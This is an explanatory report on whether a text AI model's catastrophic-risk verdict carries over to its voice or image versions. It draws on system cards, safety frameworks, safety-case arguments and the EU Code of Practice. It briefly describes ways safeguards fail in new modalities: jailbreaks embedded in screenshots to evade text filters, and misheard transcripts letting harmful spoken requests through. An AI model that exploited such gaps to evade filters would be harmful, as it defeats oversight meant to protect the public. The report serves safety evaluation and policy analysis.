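# Re-testing an AI model in a new modality: when a text model's risk verdict can be inherited

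## What it means for a risk verdict to carry over

Companies that build large AI models test them before release for capabilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into critical computer systems. They run most of these tests in text, with the model reading questions and writing answers or computer commands. Many models then gain speech, image input or image generation. Each of these is a modality, a form in which a model takes in or gives out information. Whenever a developer adds one, it has to decide whether the finding from the text tests still holds or it must test again.

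An early example of inheritance involves GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, that could also take in images. In a footnote to the *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), OpenAI wrote that GPT-4V "inherits the assessment" it had already made of GPT-4 for several of the gravest risks, including chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and self-replication. Inheritance means applying a parent model's risk verdict to a new modality without repeating the full assessment. The parent model is the already assessed model that the developer either builds the new feature on or compares the new model with. The risk verdict is the developer's formal finding on whether a model reaches a dangerous level of capability, or on whether its safeguards are good enough.

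### Frameworks, thresholds and system cards

A verdict needs a standard, and developers set theirs in documents they call frontier safety frameworks. In such a framework a developer lists the severe harms it worries about, fixes the levels of capability at which each harm becomes a real prospect, and commits itself to protective measures once a model gets there. Those levels are capability thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. It has three "tracked categories", each with a threshold called High:

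| Tracked category | A model is High if it... | What OpenAI requires at High |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating a known biological or chemical threat | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before outside release |
| Cybersecurity | removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, such as by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | The same, plus safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use |
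| AI self-improvement | has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to 2024 | Security controls |

Critical, the level above High, covers capabilities that create a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI requires safeguards at that level while the model is still in development.

To reach a verdict, OpenAI runs automated evaluations and compiles the results into a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI's leaders, then judges whether the model has crossed a threshold, and may ask for deeper studies first. The outcome appears in a system card, which a developer publishes with a release to describe its tests, results and safeguards. In a typical verdict, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the family as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry,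 and none as High in self-improvement. Other developers work similarly. Google DeepMind (2025), for instance, ties its mitigations to "critical capability levels", and in April 2026 it added another tier of tracked levels in some domains.

### Inputs, outputs and architectures

A new input modality changes what users can give a model. To describe a problem in text, a user has to know which details matter, but a photo can include details the user would not know to mention. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that outside testers found the model, which handles text, images and speech, could sometimes interpret contamination in bacterial growth from an image, though it made frequent errors on complex figures. Attackers can also use the new input. GPT-4V's users could put a jailbreak (a prompt written to get a model past its refusals) into a screenshot, where a text filter cannot find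 it.

A new output modality changes what the user receives. When OpenAI (2025) added image generation to GPT-4o, it noted that the feature's ability to render text and instructional diagrams brought risks distinct from those of earlier models. A new output modality also changes what a safeguard has to inspect, since a text filter cannot check a drawing. Speech is usually both an input and an output. GPT-4o responds to audio in about a third of a second on average, so any check on its spoken output has to run while the model is talking.

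How far the parent's verdict carries over depends a good deal on how the developer built the new modality. GPT-4o is a single network that OpenAI trained end to end on text, images and audio, and the same weights (the learned numbers that determine a network's behaviour) process every input and output. Inheritance looks plausible in this design because the text tests exercised the same weights that produce the spoken answers. It can still fail, because a network can retrieve the same knowledge more reliably in one modality than in another. The resulting difference in score on the same content is called a modality gap, and it can favour either modality.

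If the new model was trained separately, the parent's text tests were run on different weights. The developer can then argue only that the new model is weaker than one that fell below the threshold, so it must fall below the threshold too. This argument is only as good as the evidence that the new model is weaker. A model can be worse than its parent at nearly everything and still have one narrow skill that the parent lacks, such as drawing an accurate diagram.

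A voice assistant can also be a chain of components. Speech recognition turns the user's words into text, a text model answers, and speech synthesis reads the answer aloud. The text model is the parent itself, doing what its developer tested it on, with the usual text filters in place. Recognition errors will mostly make it less capable. This is therefore the easiest case for inheriting a verdict about capability, but that verdict doesn't cover abilities the speech components add, such as a synthesiser's ability to imitate a real person's voice.

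Actual products mix these designs. GPT-Live-1, which OpenAI released in ChatGPT in July 2026, is a voice model that conducts the conversation itself and can delegate deeper reasoning and actions to the models and tools paired with it. In OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the Safety Advisory Group found that the voice models could not plausibly be High in any category "when operating without delegation". Delegated work falls under the safeguards of whichever model does it, but users get the combined system. Outsiders cannot always tell which design a product uses. For example, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) does not state whether the image model shares weights with a text model.

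### Four premises

Under any of these designs, inheriting a favourable verdict in full means accepting an argument with four premises:

1. The parent's verdict was sound.
2. The new modality adds no capability that bears on the threshold.
3. The new modality does not make the same capability more useful to a malicious user.
4. The parent's safeguards work in the new modality.

Any one of them can fail while the others hold. For example, the developer of Larch, an invented text model, has found that it falls below the High threshold in biology and now wants to give it a live camera and a voice.

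Perhaps Larch was over the threshold all along, but the testers missed it because they used a version trained to refuse dangerous questions and scored every refusal as a wrong answer. The inherited verdict would then be wrong because the original was, not because the camera or the voice changed anything. The fault would be in elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance. OpenAI guards against this problem by testing a version that almost never refuses, at the highest-capability settings, and still treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do. A verdict that was fair when the developer reached it may therefore be out of date by the time a voice feature ships a year later.

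Now suppose the text verdict was right. Larch gave competent general advice, but it could not diagnose a failed experiment that a novice was unable to describe. Once the novice can point a camera at the dish, Larch identifies the problem. The new modality has added a capability that no typed question would have revealed.

Suppose instead that the camera is useless for laboratory work and Larch's knowledge is unchanged. A novice who would have lost their place in a long written protocol can now hear it one step at a time, with both hands free, and ask what comes next. This makes the novice more likely to succeed, even though Larch would score the same on a question-and-answer test in text and in speech.

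The safeguards can fail even when the model is no more capable than before. Suppose instead that Larch's developer had found it over the High threshold and released it anyway, because a text filter caught nearly all harmful requests. Spoken requests reach that filter as transcripts. If the transcription drops a telling word on a noisy line, the filter lets the request through, and the model, which works from the audio itself, answers it.

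In practice the failures can be hard to tell apart. OpenAI prompted ChatGPT Images 2.0 for pictures, such as infographics, that could help a novice make dangerous substances, and then asked a bioweapons expert to examine them. The expert found that in limited cases the images were accurate enough to potentially help a novice with harmful tasks. OpenAI does not report how much of this came from information the model had learned and how much from diagrams being easier to follow than paragraphs. The distinction hardly mattered for OpenAI's choice of safeguards, which it set as if the model were High in biology, but it matters a great deal when designing a test. For example, reading the old text questions aloud to Larch would be a reasonable check for new capability, but it would not show whether the questions were any good or whether spoken guidance helps a novice more than a written page.

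### Capability verdicts and safeguard verdicts

Larch's two histories correspond to two kinds of verdict. A capability verdict is a finding on whether a model reaches a dangerous-capability threshold. A safeguard verdict is a finding that refusals, filters and monitoring keep a capable model's risk acceptable. OpenAI documents the two separately, in a Capabilities Report and, for models that reach a threshold, a Safeguards Report.

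When a developer has judged a model to be below a capability threshold, the danger is that the model does better in the new modality. A lower score is reassuring if the testers tried hard to get a high one. When the verdict is about safeguards, the danger is that they work less well, because the model refuses less often or the monitor misses more. The same defect can therefore support the first kind of verdict and undermine the second. For example, a voice model that mishears technical terms will do badly on spoken biology questions, but it may also fail to recognise a request it should refuse.

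The tests also differ, because capability testers want to avoid refusals, while safeguard testers want to test the system as users will encounter it. When OpenAI checked whether GPT-4o's refusals carried over from text to speech, it gathered evidence about safeguards, not about whether speech made the model more capable.

It also matters which capability verdict the developer inherits. Inheriting "over the threshold" is the cautious choice, because the safeguards come with it. If the new model is weaker than its parent, the developer has added filters it did not need and blocked some harmless requests. OpenAI has accepted these drawbacks more than once. It treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High in biology and chemistry without definitive evidence that the model met the definition. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, reports that the company's image models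 fell below the High thresholds in biology and cybersecurity, but that it kept High-level biological safeguards on them anyway. Inheriting "under the threshold" releases the developer from the duty to apply such safeguards, so if the verdict is wrong, the model may not have the safeguards meant to limit the damage a model of its strength could do.

Inheriting an "over" is cautious, but it protects nobody if the safeguards fail in the new modality. A verdict of High also contains an "under", because it means "not Critical". According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship of July 2026, as High rather than Critical in cybersecurity. Any feature that inherits Sol's verdict also inherits the finding that Sol cannot, for example, develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without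 human help. The "not Critical" part of the verdict needs the same evidence as any other "under". The difference between the two levels is no longer theoretical, since OpenAI designated a model, Astra, Critical in cybersecurity for the first time in September 2026.

### Safety cases and the inability argument

Safety researchers can write such reasoning down as a safety case, a structured argument that leads from evidence to a claim that a system is safe. *Safety Cases* (2024) sorts the arguments within a safety case into four types, roughly in order of the power of the AI they suit. An inability argument is that a system cannot cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. A control argument is that it cannot do so given the control measures around it. A trustworthiness argument is that the system behaves well even though it could cause substantial harm. A deference argument relies on credible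 AI advisers who vouch for the system's safety.

A verdict of "below High" is an inability argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) gives almost exactly that example, a system that is safe because it crosses none of a set of capability thresholds. It also lists comparison with other systems as a possible basis for an argument. Inheritance is such a comparison: the new modality is safe because the parent was, and the two do not differ in any way that matters. This argument has a gap that is easy to miss when a system card makes it in a footnote. The inability claim covers any realistic setting, including a spoken conversation with the camera running, but the parent's tests covered typed ones. Only the premises about capability and usefulness connect those tests to the spoken setting, and each premise needs evidence.

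Inability arguments also hold only for a limited time. *Safety cases for frontier AI* predicted that systems would eventually cross the thresholds, and that developers would then have to argue that nobody will use the capabilities to cause unacceptable harm. OpenAI's flagship models have since gone through this change. In April 2025, the company wrote that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, could not yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Fifteen months later, it treated GPT-5.6 as High in both.

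OpenAI's speech and image models are less capable than its flagships, so both types of argument can now apply within one product. For GPT-Live, OpenAI argues that the voice model alone is not capable enough to pose the risk, and relies on safeguards for whatever that model hands to a flagship. A reviewer would probably look hardest at the handover, because the voice model may reword the user's request before it reaches the flagship's safeguards. OpenAI ran the card's safety evaluations with delegation switched on, which covers at least part of the problem.

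## Arguments for skipping the re-test, and the rules on them

Developers rarely give a full argument for keeping an old verdict. They usually give a reason in a sentence or two of a system card, and the cards that OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published since 2024 contain six such reasons. Some are good, but none supports all four premises on its own, so it matters which premise a reason supports and whether the developer has support for the others.

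### Relying on the text results

OpenAI ran GPT-4o's catastrophic-risk evaluations on text. Persuasion was the only category it also tested in audio, yet it concluded that the model's voice did not meaningfully increase any of these risks.

The case for skipping the re-test is stronger than it first appears. Besides pointing to the shared weights, OpenAI could argue that text is the better medium for most dangerous help. A working exploit can run to hundreds of lines of code, which nobody can use from hearing it read aloud, and a protocol full of concentrations and temperatures is hard to follow without a written copy. A model that cannot help an attacker in writing, where its answers can be long and exact, is unlikely to do much better in spoken conversation. GPT-4o also had some margin, since by OpenAI's account even its strongest models were still short of severe risk eight months later.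 A modest gap between its abilities in text and speech could therefore hardly have changed the verdict.

The argument for skipping the re-test is weakest on usefulness. OpenAI presumably tested persuasion in audio because a human-sounding voice might persuade better than print, and delivery could also matter in a laboratory, as it did for Larch's novice. OpenAI's flagship models are also now rated High in biology and cybersecurity, so they no longer have a margin below that threshold. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories, leaving it to usage policies and rules for model behaviour. A team that followed the GPT-4o procedure under the revised framework would run none of the framework's catastrophic-risk tests in audio.

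### Lower general capability

OpenAI did not run its self-improvement evaluations on the GPT-Live voice models, because both are less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking "across several intelligence evaluations". The argument is that GPT-5.5 is below the High threshold, so the less capable voice models are too.

The claim that GPT-5.5 falls far short of a strong mid-career research engineer is well documented. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the model had a median score of 50.5% at debugging the company's own research experiments. Another test used 20 problems that had each held up an OpenAI team for more than a day. The best of the three models compared, the older GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 5.8%.

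The claim about the voice models is harder to check because OpenAI does not name the intelligence tests, give the scores, or state whether the models took them in speech or text. If they took them in speech, misheard questions could have lowered their scores. The conclusion is still easy to accept for self-improvement, because a research engineer's job takes many skills at once, and a model that is worse at most things is unlikely to be better at the whole job. It would be harder to accept in biology, where one narrow skill might be enough.

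The ordering also works only where the stronger model is below the threshold. GPT-5.5 is High in biology and cybersecurity, and a model can be weaker than GPT-5.5 and still be High. OpenAI therefore needed other reasons in those two categories, and the card gives different ones for each:

| Category | What OpenAI offers for GPT-Live | Kind of support |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Delegated work gets the flagship's safeguards; monitors can interrupt or end a call; OpenAI acts against abusive accounts | Safeguards |
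| Cybersecurity | Delegated work gets the flagship's safeguards; the voice models cannot execute code and lack broad tool access of their own | Safeguards and missing means |
| AI self-improvement | Lower scores than GPT-5.5 Thinking | Comparison with a model below High |

The Safety Advisory Group found that neither voice model could plausibly be High without delegation. That finding covers all three rows, though OpenAI published no capability result to support it in biology. It may well be right, but the biology row gives reasons to tolerate a capable model without giving any reason to think the voice model is incapable.

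### Missing means

OpenAI reported no cyber or self-improvement tests for ChatGPT Images 2.0. It reasoned that image models cannot create and execute code in a way that would scale up cyberattacks or enable self-improvement, and that it therefore had no evidence of meaningful risk in either category.

An argument of this kind can be stronger than a test. A better prompt might have drawn out more capability than the test found, but no prompt can give a model a command line it doesn't have. The argument also fits the High threshold in cybersecurity, which is about removing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, because having to copy code out of pictures adds a bottleneck.

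Creating code and executing it are separate abilities, though. OpenAI lists dense text among the things Images 2.0 does well, and code is dense text. A user could ask for a picture of a program, extract the text with ordinary software and run it elsewhere. The release also included a thinking mode that adds reasoning, web search and other tool use to image generation, so the product could do more than the image model alone. Having no evidence of a risk also means little if nobody has run a test that could detect it.

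Five months later, OpenAI tested the cyber capability of the models in ChatGPT Images 2.5 by having them write their answers inside images, and found them below High. It still used the argument about code, but only for self-improvement, and OpenAI does not explain the change. The result agrees with what OpenAI had assumed in April, so the argument was probably a good guess, but the test gave OpenAI a firmer reason to believe that assumption.

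The argument that a model lacks the means to cause harm also stops holding once the model gains those means. OpenAI handles this well in the GPT-Live card, where it notes that the voice models have no code execution at launch and commits to reassessing the cyber safeguards before it enables more tools. The Images 2.0 card includes no such commitment.

### Delegation

When GPT-Live passes a hard question to a flagship model, the risk verdict hardly has to carry over to a new modality. The flagship model does the dangerous part of the work in text, the modality in which OpenAI assessed it, and under its own safeguards.

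The difficulty is that the voice model answers some questions itself, without the flagship's safeguards. OpenAI covers these with separate checks that run during the conversation and can steer the reply, play a spoken safety message or end the call. The product therefore has two sets of safeguards, and a request goes through both only if the voice model delegates it to the flagship.

The published results also don't measure what the combined system can do in biology or cybersecurity. The Safety Advisory Group's finding excludes delegation, although people use the product with it. The card's safety evaluations include delegation, but they measure how the models handle things like sexual content and emotional reliance.

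OpenAI could reasonably argue that no such test is needed, because the combination contains a High model and so counts as High and comes with the flagship's safeguards. But this argument depends entirely on how well those safeguards work in a spoken conversation. Internal and external red teamers (people who attack a system to find its faults) tested the voice models' safety training in a baseline round and two more rounds as OpenAI improved it. The topics OpenAI lists include impersonation, self-harm, scams and distorted audio, but not biology or cybersecurity.

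### Same weights, another setting

GPT-5.5 Pro has no new modality, but it is a useful comparison because OpenAI published some scores for both Pro and the standard model. Pro is GPT-5.5 with extra parallel computation at answer time. For GPT-5, OpenAI called the standard model's safety results "strong proxies" for the Pro version and did not rerun the evaluations. It used the same phrase for GPT-5.5, but tested Pro separately where it judged that the extra computation could materially affect the risk or the safeguards needed.

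Scores did differ in those exceptions. On a multiple-choice test of laboratory knowledge that people learn only by doing the work, experts' consensus answers score 80%. GPT-5.5 scored below that and Pro scored 81.67%. On a set of biochemistry tasks, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 30.97%, GPT-5.5 scored 32.32% and Pro scored 39.26%. Changing the setting on the same weights added about seven points, roughly five times the gain from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5.

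Neither result changed the verdict. OpenAI was already treating GPT-5.5 as High in biology, and the biochemistry gain was far short of the 30% jump that OpenAI had set in advance as a reason to investigate. The same gain might have mattered a great deal if the parent model had been just under a threshold.

A new modality usually changes more than the amount of computation. The input takes a different form, the answers may be shorter, and the developer has often trained the model further. So shared weights are a fair reason to start from the parent's result, as long as the developer then tests wherever the change is likely to matter, as OpenAI did with Pro. OpenAI skipped one set of hacking challenges for Pro because GPT-5.5 already scored too close to the maximum for an improvement to show. That is a good reason to skip the test, but it isn't evidence that the two versions are equally capable.

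### Another model's results

Google DeepMind's image models are the barest example of inheritance. The frontier safety section of the *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) reports that the company evaluated Gemini 3 Pro, the model on which the image generator is based, and that it reached none of the company's critical capability levels. The card gives no result for the image model itself and no reason why the parent model's result should apply to it. The card also says that the company tests in line with its Frontier Safety Framework, so it may have done more testing than it published.

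A reason would have been useful, because the same card documents a new ability. Human raters scored the image model well above its rivals on infographics, and Google DeepMind recommends it for intricate diagrams. OpenAI's bioweapons expert was worried about Images 2.0's ability to make infographics. Google DeepMind also lists blurry small text and limited factual accuracy among its model's weaknesses, which count against the concern. Nobody has publicly made an argument about biological risk that considers both the ability and the weaknesses.

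Three months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card* (2026) did include an argument. The company had evaluated Gemini 3.1 Pro, then its most generally capable model, and found it below every critical level. Its assessments also showed that Flash Image was "likely to perform similarly", so the company was confident that Flash Image was unlikely to reach any of those levels.

This is an improvement, but oddly the verdict comes from Gemini 3.1 Pro and not from Gemini 3 Flash, the model on which Google DeepMind based Flash Image. That could be justified if Gemini 3.1 Pro were clearly stronger than Flash Image, because a verdict on the strongest member of a family would cover the rest. The claim, however, is that the two perform similarly, so it matters how far below the critical levels Gemini 3.1 Pro was. The card also does not describe the assessments behind the claim. Moreover,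 the ranking of text models does not settle the ranking of image models. Flash is Google's lighter line, yet raters preferred Flash Image to Gemini 3 Pro Image overall, by 1073 points to 1021 on a scale like the one used to rank chess players.

### Treating the new modality as over the threshold

A developer can avoid most of these arguments by treating the new modality as if it had crossed the threshold and applying the safeguards for that level. OpenAI did this in biology with ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU, describes doing the same wherever the company could not rule out that a model had reached a new threshold.

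A little notation makes the logic clearer. Say that p is the probability that the new feature really is over the threshold, and H is the harm to expect if it is and goes out unprotected. The safeguards would prevent a share e of that harm, and they cost C, counting both the engineering and the harmless requests they block. Applying them is worthwhile if

p × e × H > C

Capability tests estimate p. When H is thousands of deaths, even a small p satisfies the inequality, so the developer doesn't need a precise estimate. It saves the cost of the tests and doesn't have to worry that poor elicitation has led it to underestimate p. It also doesn't have to determine whether a diagram or a voice makes the same knowledge more useful.

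The developer still has to measure e. If the filters miss most harmful requests in the new modality, e is close to zero and the precaution does little to reduce risk, whatever level of protection the system card states. The developer may also have to build the safeguards first. OpenAI expects to reuse safeguards so widely that most deployments will need few new ones, but for Images 2.0 it had to write an image-specific version of its biological policy and apply it to every input and output.

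Precaution also covers only the category and level for which the developer adopts it. OpenAI's precaution about biology in Images 2.0 did not cover cybersecurity. Precaution is also practical at High but not at Critical, because under the April 2025 framework OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level. A developer is therefore unlikely to treat a voice feature as Critical as a precaution. If it treats the feature as High, it still needs evidence for the "not Critical" part of an inherited verdict.

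### The EU's test for "similarly safe or safer" models

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the market. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to comply, and it sets out when a developer may do less for one model because of what it knows about another.

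The developer first needs a "safe reference model". For a given systemic risk, a model qualifies if it meets three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the code's safety chapter came out, or it has been through the full risk assessment, with an acceptable result and a report to the EU's AI Office.
2. The developer has sufficient visibility into its architecture, capabilities, propensities (behavioural tendencies), affordances (what its set-up allows it to do, such as use tools) and safety mitigations. The code assumes this for a developer's own models.
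3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its systemic risks are unacceptable.

The new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" for that risk if it meets three more:

1. After going through risk identification, the developer does not reasonably foresee any materially different risk scenario from those of the reference model.
2. On relevant light-weight benchmarks that are at least state of the art, all its scores are lower than or equal to the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
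3. No known difference between the models, in any of the characteristics listed above, could reasonably be foreseen to raise the risk materially, and there are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has materially increased.

The developer must also leave a safety margin on the benchmark scores and the known differences, wide enough to allow for measurement error and missing information.

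The published copies of this test differ. The *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's web copy, requires benchmarks to cover both general capabilities and capabilities specific to the risk, but omits architecture and affordances from the differences to consider. The omission matters here because a new modality nearly always changes what users can do with a model, and often changes its architecture.

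A new modality could meet the criteria for some risks and not for others. A voice version of a tested text model probably creates no materially different cyber scenario. That is harder to say of manipulation, which the code requires every developer to consider. Samwald and colleagues single out long exchanges and influence that people cannot reasonably detect, and a voice that could pass for a person on the telephone allows a kind of deception that text chat does not.

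The benchmark criterion is hard to apply because it needs a score for both models. A model that produces only images can't be scored on a written test until someone converts the test, and its text parent can't be scored on a drawing test. The arguments in the published cards would also need more evidence to show that they meet the criterion. OpenAI cites "several" intelligence evaluations, which falls short of a criterion covering all the relevant scores, particularly if some of them must be specific to the risk. Google DeepMind's claim that a model is "likely to perform similarly" might meet the criterion, depending on what its assessments were.

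The criterion about differences has a separate weakness, because it covers only known differences. A developer that has not tested the new modality will know of fewer of them. The duty to first identify risks partly makes up for this, but a lot depends on how hard the developer looks.

The clause was meant for cases such as smaller models in the same family. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk about the code, uses the example of Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, three sizes of one model family. A developer that shows the largest is safe and gives the other two similar mitigations would have little left to do for them. A model in a new modality needs some testing before it fits the criteria that a smaller model in the same modality fits naturally.

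A developer whose model qualifies does not have to bring in independent evaluators. It also does not have to publish summaries, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. It must still explain to the AI Office how the model meets each criterion. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

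A developer that adds a modality to a model already on sale must also update its report to the AI Office if the model's capabilities or affordances change materially. If it made the change deliberately, it must finish the update and the underlying risk assessment before release. The code lists the ability to process multiple modalities among the capabilities that can be a source of systemic risk, so it would be hard to argue that adding speech or images does not change the model's capabilities. The developer first judges whether the change is material. It may also reuse any part of the old assessment that is still appropriate, which in effect allows it to inherit the verdict in part.

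These duties apply only to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, so a small, separately trained speech or image model might not be subject to the duties.

### What triggers a new assessment at OpenAI

OpenAI applies its Preparedness Framework to any new or updated deployment that has "a plausible chance" of reaching a threshold whose risks no existing Safeguards Report addresses. Its examples include every frontier model it plans to release and any significant change in deployment conditions that leaves the existing reports "no longer reasonably applicable". Significant new features count as such a change. OpenAI does not mention modalities by name, but live speech or image generation would surely be a significant new feature. The Safety Advisory Group decides ambiguous cases.

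The rule is sensible but somewhat circular. Evaluations are the usual way to find out whether a model could plausibly reach a threshold, but this rule requires a judgment on that question before deciding whether to run them. The finding that the GPT-Live voice models could not "plausibly" be High reads much like an answer to this scoping question, which would explain why so few capability results support it.

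The framework also has a shortcut, in a footnote, for models that OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or compresses from a parent below High. These models ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain in capability. For features built on today's flagships, the shortcut helps only with the self-improvement category, because the flagships are High in the other two.

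For models under the EU rules, OpenAI follows the code closely, with one difference that matters for new modalities. The code's examples of reasons to update the report include a material change in how a model is used or built into other systems. In OpenAI's version of that example, the change must materially increase risk. If a company learned that its text model was about to become a voice assistant, the code would require it to reassess the model, whereas under OpenAI's wording it would first have to believe that adding voice made the model more dangerous.

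## Converting text evaluations into speech

The EU code's benchmark criterion requires a score for both the parent and the new model. A developer that adds speech can easily get the new model's score by having a synthetic voice read out its existing written test. This is a converted evaluation, a text test in which the developer has turned the questions, answers or both into speech or images. Keeping the questions and marking the same is meant to isolate the effect of the new modality, but the conversion usually causes some of the change in score. A developer that can't tell how much will misread the result.

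### The pipeline for GPT-4o

OpenAI set out the method in the GPT-4o card in 2024. It works like this:

1. Take a prompt from an existing text evaluation.
2. Turn it into audio with a text-to-speech system (OpenAI used its own, Voice Engine).
3. Play the audio to the model, which answers aloud.
4. Take a transcript of the spoken answer.
5. Score the transcript with the grader that already scores written answers.

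OpenAI scored the audio directly only when an evaluation concerned the sound itself, such as checking whether the model had unintentionally imitated someone's voice. For the other evaluations, it could reuse its existing text datasets and grading tools.

It applied the pipeline first to its safety tests. "Not unsafe" is the share of prompts that drew no unsafe answer, and "not over-refuse" is the share of harmless requests that the model did not turn down. The card gives two sets of results, one in the main text and one in an appendix:

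| Measure | Main text: text | Main text: audio | Appendix: text | Appendix: audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not unsafe | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| Not over-refuse | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The appendix also breaks the first measure down into six severe categories, such as violent crime and instructions for self-harm. In all six, the model was at least as safe in audio as in text. None is specifically about biology or cybersecurity.

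OpenAI does not explain why the model is slightly less safe in audio on one set and slightly safer on the other. It also doesn't give the number of prompts in either set, so nobody outside the company can calculate confidence intervals for the 0.95 and the 0.93. Still, both sets support its conclusion that refusals the model learned in text mostly carried over to speech. However, a badly converted prompt can improve the "not unsafe" score. If the synthetic voice garbles a dangerous request, the model may answer a different question or ask the user to repeat the request, and the grader will count either response as safe.

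For its capability checks, OpenAI ran spoken versions of four standard benchmarks: TriviaQA (general knowledge), part of MMLU (exam questions across many subjects), and HellaSwag and Lambada (common sense and continuing a text). It put the questions to GPT-4o in three of its own system voices and in voices generated from 27 samples of English speakers from many countries. The model did marginally but not significantly worse with the voices generated from human samples.

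That compares voices with other voices. OpenAI published no text score beside it, and because it used only a random sample of the questions, it warned readers not to compare the results with published scores on the same benchmarks. The checks therefore show that a speaker's accent made little difference to GPT-4o, but they can't show whether the model answered spoken questions more or less accurately than written ones.

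Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI reports that it ran 22 medical evaluations in text and that GPT-4o beat its predecessor on 21 of them. It acknowledges under the limitations that future work would have to test whether the text-audio transfer it saw for refusals extends to these evaluations. The phrase "strong text-audio transfer" covers only refusals, but a reader could easily take it as a finding about the whole model.

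### What conversion leaves out

OpenAI acknowledged that equations and code are awkward to read aloud, and that synthetic speech loses meaning conveyed by spacing and symbols. It either skipped such questions or rewrote them first. It also acknowledged that, even for ordinary prose, a wrong answer might come from the model or from an error in the synthetic speech.

Synthetic speech may also differ from the speech of real users, who vary in intonation and may be in noisy rooms with other people talking over them. Testers had seen GPT-4o's safety behaviour weaken with poor audio, background noise, echoes and interruptions, though OpenAI called this evidence anecdotal. Finally, a transcript leaves out anything that is only audible, such as sound effects or a sudden change of voice.

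Leaving out code and notation would matter little for most uses of a voice assistant, but it removes much of what matters in catastrophic-risk testing. OpenAI's cyber evaluation of GPT-4o consisted of 172 hacking challenges, in which the model had to find hidden strings of text in deliberately vulnerable systems. Using a standard set of hacking tools for up to 30 rounds per attempt, the model solved 19% of the high-school-level challenges and almost none of the harder ones. A synthetic voice could read out the opening instruction, but the program output, error messages and commands that follow are all text, so the converted test would barely involve speech. If the voice read out everything, the test would measure something that no attacker would bother to do.

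Questions about security can still be used after conversion, but they are a much weaker test. Computer security and virology were among the 12 MMLU subjects that OpenAI tested in speech. No chemistry subject was included, and OpenAI says that it excluded tasks with heavy mathematical or scientific notation. Another difficulty with chemistry is that a single misheard syllable can change the substance. Sulphate and sulphite sound nearly alike, as do methyl and ethyl.

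Biology evaluations are easier to convert. OpenAI had a set of questions on troubleshooting and practical laboratory know-how, and GPT-4o scored 69% on them in text. These questions are probably mostly prose, and the pipeline for reading them aloud already existed, so running them in speech would have taken little work. That test would have been a far better basis for the inherited verdict than the trivia questions were.

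OpenAI skipped code and notation on the grounds that users were unlikely to speak them to the voice feature. That is fair for ordinary users of a 2024 product, but less convincing now that a spoken request can start work on code that nobody reads aloud. OpenAI has shown GPT-Live-1 handing tasks to Codex, its coding agent. The flagship's safeguards cover that work, but a test made only of questions people can say aloud would miss it.

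Questions containing notation can sometimes be converted into speech, as Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (VERA), a benchmark. They started with about 22,000 written questions and dropped any that depended on a diagram, required the listener to remember too many things at once or could not be pronounced clearly. A language model rewrote the rest to be spoken, for example changing "≥" to "greater than or equal to". Another model scored each rewritten question for whether it still required the same reasoning, and the team checked 200 by hand. The final set has 2,931 questions, including 115 from a mathematics competition.

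So with more effort, a developer could convert more than OpenAI did. But filtering keeps the questions that suit speech best, so the measured gap between text and speech will tend to be smaller than it would be on the whole test. The developer should also run the rewritten questions in text, because rewriting alone may make a question easier or harder.

### How large the gap is

Researchers have measured the modality gap for speech several times since GPT-4o came out, and their results range from almost nothing to more than 40 percentage points. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what they compared.

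For *Evaluating Audio Reasoning with Big Bench Audio* (2024), the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had 23 synthetic voices read out 1,000 reasoning puzzles, then checked transcripts of the recordings against the original text. It also varied whether the question and the answer were text or speech. GPT-4o scored 92% when both were text, 74% when only the answer was spoken and 66% when both were spoken, so most of the drop appeared when the answer was spoken. A chain of speech recognition, the text version of GPT-4o and speech synthesis lost very little, as one would expect when the text model still does the reasoning.

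In VERA, Lin and colleagues tested 12 voice systems on five subjects and compared them with the best text models available. On the mathematics problems, GPT-5 scored 74.8% in text and OpenAI's GPT-realtime scored 6.1% in speech.

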